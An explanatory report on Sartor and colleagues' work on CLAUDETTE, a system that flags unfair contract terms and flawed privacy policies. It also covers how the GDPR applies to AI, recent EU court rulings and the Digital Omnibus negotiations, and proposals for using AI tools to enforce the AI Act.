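| System | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDETTE's combined system | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 20 | 2 | 47 |
| o3-mini, no examples | 20 | 2 | 27 |
| BERT, adjusted as above | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The LLMs' results are more useful to a consumer organisation than their F1 scores indicate. Its lawyers would read 47 sentences flagged by o3-mini instead of 22 flagged by CLAUDETTE, and would find two more unfair ones. But o3-mini's 27 false alarms would make it almost useless to a consumer who wants a quick warning. Some of these may not be errors, because the experts marked only eight types of clause, so a flagged clause that is unfair in some other way counts as a false alarm.

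Better instructions reduce the problem. Panarelli and colleagues, who include Sartor and other members of the CLAUDETTE team, tested seven open models that a consumer organisation could run on its own computers. The models tended to call clauses unfair even when they had nothing to do with any of the nine types, so the researchers asked them first whether a clause concerned, say, arbitration, and only then whether it was unfair. With this method the largest model, Qwen-32B, reached a macro-F1 of 72 per cent, against 78 for the best version of BERT. Both averages include the easy category of harmless sentences. Without it, the gap widens slightly, to about 69 against 76 per cent.

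BERT was also about a thousand times faster, taking one or two milliseconds per clause. The difference matters to an authority that wants to monitor thousands of contracts, though hardly for a single one. On these results, the small trained model was the better choice where labelled contracts existed. But neither study tested the strongest LLMs of 2026, which may well have closed the gap.

### Privacy policies

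Privacy policies are harder to check than contracts because a policy can break the law by omitting required information. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR list what an organisation must tell people, such as the purposes of the processing, how long it will keep the data, and their right to complain to an authority. Since an omission leaves no sentence to flag, a program has to check whether each required item is present.

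The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents national consumer groups, funded a first attempt to assess privacy policies. In *CLAUDETTE meets GDPR*, published on 2 July 2018, less than six weeks after the GDPR began to apply, Contissa, Docter and colleagues (2018) examined the policies of 14 services, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Uber. They looked for missing information, unclear language and questionable uses of data. Of 3,658 sentences, they marked 11.0 per cent as unclear and 33.9 per cent as potentially unlawful because they gave too little information or described problematic processing. They judged that none of the policies met the GDPR's requirements.

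Microsoft's policy, for example, stated that the company could infer people's interests from other data but did not explain how. Epic Games told users who wanted to limit the data it received from other websites to change their settings on those websites.

These findings came from people, who read and marked all 14 policies mainly to create training data, although press reports credited artificial intelligence. Contissa and colleagues also stressed that they did not claim to have shown that any company had broken the law.

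The classifier Contissa and colleagues trained on these annotations did much worse than the one for contracts. On problematic and unclear clauses combined, machine learning with hand-written patterns reached a recall of 75 per cent and a precision of 47 per cent, so more than half of its flags were wrong. For unclear language alone, precision was only 32 per cent. They expected a larger data set to improve the results, as it had for the contract classifier when its corpus grew from 20 to 50 documents. But vagueness may be inherently harder to learn, since it depends on what a reader needs to know as well as on the words.

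Hand-written patterns did well on standard phrases. They found statements about automated decision-making with 95 per cent precision and 83 per cent recall, and statements about the right to complain with 94 per cent precision and 91 per cent recall. They were less suited to explanations of why a company uses data, which vary much more. So a program can often confirm that a policy mentions a required item, but has more trouble judging whether the explanation is good enough.

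Later work from the same circle has been modest in scale. In 2024, Grundler and colleagues studied the detection of vague clauses in a corpus of 30 policies. PRIMA, a project on privacy infringements that ran until February 2026, also collected 30 policies, in English and Italian, according to the University of Bologna's *PRIMA (PRivacy Infringements Machine-Advice)*. The project's researchers built a new data set and tested how well language models find and classify clauses.

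In 2025, Palka, Lagioia, Liepina, Lippi and Sartor made a more radical proposal to make privacy policies longer and let LLMs read them. Lawmakers have wanted policies to be both complete and easy to read, but a complete description of what a large company does with data is too long for most people. If an LLM reads the policy and answers each person's questions, the length no longer matters. The researchers drafted complete and unambiguous policies and asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 questions about them. They also had legal experts and LLMs examine real policies. They considered the results good enough to recommend that the law require such policies.

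The proposal suits LLMs, which answer questions about ordinary policies better than lay readers do, though they do less well when information is scattered or missing. But the researchers wrote their test policies to be clear, whereas a company may prefer to be vague. If a company promises only to keep data "as long as necessary", an LLM cannot extract a retention period from its policy. The proposal therefore depends on someone enforcing the duty to write complete policies, and CLAUDETTE was meant to make that enforcement easier. People who rely on an LLM because they cannot read the policy themselves will also find it hard to notice the LLM's mistakes.

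### From flagged clauses to enforcement

CLAUDETTE's scores depend on annotators' marks. The annotators agreed closely with one another (0.871, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they came from one research group and followed its guidelines, so their agreement shows only that they applied the guidelines consistently.

The guidelines also made part of the task easier. In the corpus of 142 contracts, every clause on unilateral change, termination, content removal, acceptance by use or inclusion of the privacy policy counts as unfair. These five types account for more than half of the unfair labels. A program can score well on them by recognising the subject of a clause, without distinguishing fair versions from unfair ones. This may be enough for a tool that flags clauses for lawyers to review, but it is weak evidence that machine learning can apply a standard such as good faith.

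The contracts are also ageing. The researchers began downloading them in 2017, and the original 50 include the terms of Musical.ly, a video app that became part of TikTok in 2018. Panarelli and colleagues acknowledge that such data sets may become obsolete as companies change their wording. Companies might even change it to avoid detection. If regulators relied on a program that looks for "sole discretion", a company's lawyers could reserve the same power in different words.

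A further objection is that the text of a privacy policy is weaker evidence of a breach than the text of a contract. The law forbids unfair contract terms themselves, so the text is the main evidence. Most of the GDPR governs what organisations do with data, and a policy is only the organisation's own account of that. A company with a flawless policy may still sell data illegally, and a clumsy policy doesn't prove that a company mishandles data. A text classifier can check whether a policy gives people the information the GDPR requires, but investigators need other evidence, such as records of where the data went, to check compliance with the rest.

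There is little public evidence that consumer bodies or regulators use CLAUDETTE routinely. BEUC paid for the 2018 study, and Kasper Drazewski of BEUC co-wrote the work on explanations, so at least one major consumer organisation took a close interest. The researchers also built a program that checks every night whether privacy policies have changed, which an understaffed authority could well use. But the project's website still calls the technology "experimental". Accuracy may not be the main obstacle to routine use, because a lawyer still has to assess each clause the tool flags, and someone has to bring the case.

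## What does Sartor argue about the GDPR, the AI Act and their enforcement?

The GDPR never mentions AI. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, a study published by a European Parliament panel on science and technology, Sartor and Lagioia (2020) examined how the regulation applies to it. They concluded that the GDPR needs no major changes to deal with AI, but that it gives organisations too little guidance on how to comply. Under many of its provisions, a company must balance its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses, and it risks a heavy fine if it gets the balance wrong. Sartor and Lagioia feared that this would discourage small companies from new ventures. They wanted data protection authorities to provide specific guidance and realistic examples.

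Sartor's other studies for the Parliament include one on consumer protection in digital services (2020) and one on informed consent to targeted advertising (2021), written with Lagioia and Federico Galli. Later law has tested the GDPR study most directly.

### Training a model and judging a person

Much of the study's argument depends on the distinction between training a model on personal data and using it to assess someone. Suppose a bank trains a program on the records of past borrowers and then uses it to assess a new applicant. The records are personal data, but according to Sartor and Lagioia the trained model is not, because it only links combinations of age, income, job and so on to a likelihood of default. The new applicant's details and risk score are both personal data. Sartor and Lagioia therefore treat training more leniently than scoring.

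| GDPR rule | Training on past borrowers' records | Scoring a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation: no reuse of data for an incompatible purpose | Usually compatible, if the bank guards against misuse | Needs a strict check |
| Data minimisation: no more data than necessary | Looser, especially if codes replace names | Extra data only if the benefit outweighs the risk |
| Legal ground | The bank's "legitimate interest" may be enough | The applicant should be able to consent or opt out |
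| Right to erasure | Covers the records but not the model | Covers the score |

The reason for the leniency is that one record makes almost no difference to a model trained on a vast number of them. The main danger to a past borrower is that someone leaks or misuses the record. The bank can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation) and anonymising the data once the model is finished. Scoring, however, affects the applicant directly. Sartor and Lagioia give the example of an insurer that feeds a patient's medical data into a model to set the patient's premium, so that information the patient gave to get treatment is used against them.

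They also rely on the presumption that reusing data for statistical purposes is compatible with the original purpose. Under the GDPR, however, processing is statistical only if nobody uses the result to support decisions about particular people. Market research can meet that condition, but a bank trains a credit model to make such decisions. For a credit model, the argument for compatibility has to rest on the small effect on each past borrower and on the bank's safeguards.

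Sartor and Lagioia are stricter about inferences. They count an inference as new personal data even when it is only a probability, such as when a program infers someone's sexual orientation from their face or their reliability from their online activity. The company then needs a legal ground for making the inference, and the person has a right to see it. The right to correct an inference is more limited, but it can apply even if the statistics are sound. For example, students from one university may on average have weaker skills than students from another, but a student with top marks from the first should be able to contest a prediction based on that average.

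Sartor and Lagioia also recommend a duty to make only reasonable inferences, an idea they take from the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. The inputs would have to be acceptable grounds for judging someone, the inferred information relevant to the decision, and the data and methods reliable. They say some uses would already fail the GDPR's legitimate interest test, such as systems that detect people's attitudes from their faces or rate workers through pervasive surveillance.

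### What the courts and regulators decided

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject" to certain automated decisions. Sartor and Lagioia read this as a prohibition, which binds a company even if nobody objects. They also take "decision" to include any stance towards a person that someone is likely to act on, such as a credit score.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), states that the GDPR permits scoring only under certain conditions. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* quotes the ruling that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22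 by leaving the formal refusal to a bank.

Sartor and Lagioia had also warned that the person formally in charge of a decision may simply carry out the computer's suggestion, because they cannot see what it is based on or because a proper review would take more effort than the decision seems to merit. The SCHUFA ruling addresses this problem by focusing on how much the score actually influences the decision. Sartor and Lagioia also think Article 22 applies only to decisions that involve profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. This narrower reading remains untested, because credit scoring is profiling and the Court did not need to settle the point.

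The study left open whether people have a right to an explanation of an individual decision. One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, mentions such a right, but Article 22 omits it from the safeguards that companies must "at least" provide. Sartor and Lagioia thought the legislators might have meant explanations only as good practice, or might have meant to require them whenever feasible. They recommended a duty to explain decisions to the extent that the technology allows it and the cost is reasonable.

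In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU decided that there is such a right, based on people's right of access to their data. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the assessment firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. This is stricter than the study's recommendation, which would have let companies object on grounds of cost.

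The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Sartor and Lagioia had already noticed a difficulty with explanations of this kind, which they illustrate with a woman on an average income who has a mortgage and is refused another. She would have succeeded with a much higher income or without the first mortgage. They would name the existing mortgage as the reason, because an average income is normal and the mortgage sets her apart from the standard case. Most refusals have several such possible explanations, and the Court's summary does not specify how to choose between them.

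Sartor and Lagioia warned against expecting too much of explanations. Like consent, explanations depend on individuals who have little time and know less than the company, and someone who finds a mistake may still not get a better decision. The Austrian customer's case supports the warning. The customer had won a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but the court asked to enforce it still had to ask the EU Court of Justice what the firm must do.

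The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, issued its opinion on AI models in December 2024, four and a half years after Sartor and Lagioia called for guidance. It rejected a general rule that trained models contain no personal data. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining the training data from it, deliberately or through ordinary use, is insignificant, and it requires authorities to assess this case by case. The study's claim remains plausible for its own example, since a simple model of loan defaults need not retain anything about an identifiable borrower. But an LLM can memorise passages of its training text and repeat them. If a model contains personal data, the right to erasure may apply to it, contrary to what Sartor and Lagioia concluded.

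The Board accepted that a company's legitimate interest can justify training if the training is necessary and people's interests do not outweigh the company's. This is close to the study's reading. The opinion did not examine when a company may reuse old data for AI, so the study's flexible view of purpose limitation is still open to dispute.

### Does the GDPR need changing after all?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on data would have narrowed the definition of personal data, relaxed Article 22 of the GDPR, and confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and use AI. The Commission thus assumed that the GDPR did need substantial changes.

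Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on a law and economics blog, defends the package's AI provisions as necessary to settle questions that the Board had "deliberately left unresolved". On this view, Sartor and Lagioia were right in 2020 that guidance was lacking, but wrong to expect regulators to supply it. The article calls the lack of provisions on how authorities are organised the package's greatest weakness, because the authorities that read the GDPR strictly would also read the new exemptions narrowly.

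The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position several times. Its first compromise dropped the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A second draft, of 15 April 2026, also rejected the clause on AI and legitimate interest, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (2026). However, White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position the Council agreed on 21 October contains a version of the clause, although it keeps the existing definition of personal data.

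None of this is law yet. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree strongly. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand rules out any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation. They also have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

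The Council's clause resembles the study's view of training because both rely on legitimate interest and a right to object. Sartor and Lagioia expected companies to pseudonymise training data in most cases, but according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the Council would also allow training on unpseudonymised data.

The privacy group noyb objects to a second difference. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the clause covers all processing "in the context of AI", whether a company is training a product or using one. If so, the clause drops the distinction between training a model and judging a person, although the study argued for leniency only in training. The Council also refers to safeguards, but noyb replies that the GDPR would require them even without the clause.

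Stroebele Romero reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected on a different ground, arguing that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Sartor and Lagioia avoid this problem because they apply the regulation's general principles to AI and don't ask for a special permission for it.

Other objections to the Omnibus also apply to the study. In its position on the GDPR changes, EDRi (2026) criticises the Commission for declaring reuse for research compatible with the original purpose without the usual case-by-case assessment, and for defining research so broadly that it could include commercial AI development. Sartor and Lagioia also want data to be broadly reusable for scientific and statistical AI, though with precautions against abuse. Critics of this approach see purpose limitation as a promise to the person who provided the data. Someone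 who posted a message online fifteen years ago could not have taken LLMs into account, and the message's very small effect on the model is little comfort to them.

The argument from small effects has a further weakness. It applies to every person in a training set, so under it, nobody has grounds to object, even if the finished model harms them as a group. Sartor and Lagioia recognise this danger and give the example of a model trained on patients' genetic data to predict illness. Employers or insurers then use the predictions against everyone with the same traits. They reply that the GDPR mainly protects individuals, and that politically accountable bodies should decide, after wide debate, which uses society will accept. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the group unprotected until those bodies act.

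The Commission's plan for Article 22 raises a similar dispute. The article allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, and Sartor and Lagioia suggest that a very large number of job applications could make automation necessary. They also ask whether human involvement will become redundant if machines judge better. The Commission wanted the law to include a similarly generous test, under which a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. EDRi objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council's first compromise left the article unchanged, so the courts may still have to decide what "necessary" means.

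### Should regulators use AI to enforce the AI Act?

In *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, an article written with CompuLaw funding, Micklitz and Sartor (2024) argue that companies and authorities can comply with the AI Act and enforce it only if they develop suitable procedures, skills and tools, including AI. Hans-W. Micklitz specialises in European consumer and economic law.

They attribute the difficulty to how the Act divides the work. Companies that build high-risk systems must assess the risks, document the system and often certify for themselves that it meets the requirements. Public authorities must then supervise the companies' internal procedures as well as the systems. The rules are also layered, from the Act itself through technical standards and Commission guidelines to voluntary codes. Hundreds of national authorities, many of them short of staff, have to exchange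 information with one another and with the Commission.

Micklitz and Sartor recommend AI tools for five jobs. The examples below are hypothetical.

1. **Assessing systems.** An authority could send a bank's scoring program thousands of invented loan applications and check whether changing only the applicant's sex changes the score.
2. **Handling documentation.** A program could check whether the bank's technical file is complete and whether its parts contradict one another.
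3. **Supporting communication.** If an Austrian authority reports an incident, a program could translate the report and send it to the other authorities that supervise the same system.
4. **Matching facts to legal requirements.** A program could compare the bank's account of how its staff can override a score with the Act's rules on human oversight.
5. **Detecting violations committed through AI.** A program could search online shops for signs that software is manipulating customers.

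They cite CLAUDETTE as a tool that already works. But it needs only public documents, while much of the evidence under the AI Act is in confidential files that an authority has to request. Documentation and communication seem the safest tasks to start with, because an official can correct a bad translation or look for a missing page. A mistake in matching facts to law is more serious and harder to notice.

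Micklitz and Sartor insist that people must remain in control. The 2020 study gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. It explains why bank employees approve a computer's suggestions without real review, and the explanation applies equally to officials who check an AI tool's findings. An understaffed authority adopts such a tool because its officials lack the time to read everything, so they may not reread the files the tool has processed. Human control would need practical support, such as regular checks of a random sample of files that the tool had passed.

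Authorities could also become dependent on the companies they supervise. The most capable LLMs come from a few large firms, which the AI Act also regulates. Using one of their models to investigate its maker or a competitor would create a conflict of interest. The authority would also have to send confidential files to the firm's servers, unless the firm let it run the model elsewhere. Running open models on its own computers would avoid part of the problem, and the CLAUDETTE researchers' tests of such models on contract terms suggest that they can be good enough for some tasks. But the authority would then need engineers to maintain them, which is expensive for a body already short of staff.

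The best-known test of whether LLMs can do the fourth job is AIReg-Bench, which Bill Marino and colleagues published in 2025. They had an LLM write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Legal experts and several LLMs then rated how well each excerpt complied with particular articles of the AI Act. The best models' ratings were close to the experts', which is encouraging, and today's models are considerably stronger.

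However, the test leaves out much of an inspector's work. Each excerpt is short and contains the relevant facts, while a real file may be long, vague or untrue. The result therefore supports using LLMs to sort files and flag weak ones. An authority still needs inspections, witnesses or tests of the system itself, because a technical file, like a privacy policy, is only the company's own account.

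There has been little chance to try any of this in practice. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as LLMs, since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems and for the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models. The Commission proposed in the AI part of the Digital Omnibus to delay the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on that part on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. A delay gives authorities time to build and test tools, but it also postpones evidence of how well the Act's complicated supervision system works without them.

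Micklitz and Sartor leave aside court actions by consumer groups and other organisations, which they think need a separate analysis. In 2020 Sartor and Lagioia wanted the law to make collective enforcement easier, and argued that civil society needs its own AI tools to detect abuses. Such groups could act where an authority is too slow or too close to industry. They could use many of the same programs as an authority, but they can't demand a company's files, so they would mostly have to test AI systems from the outside.
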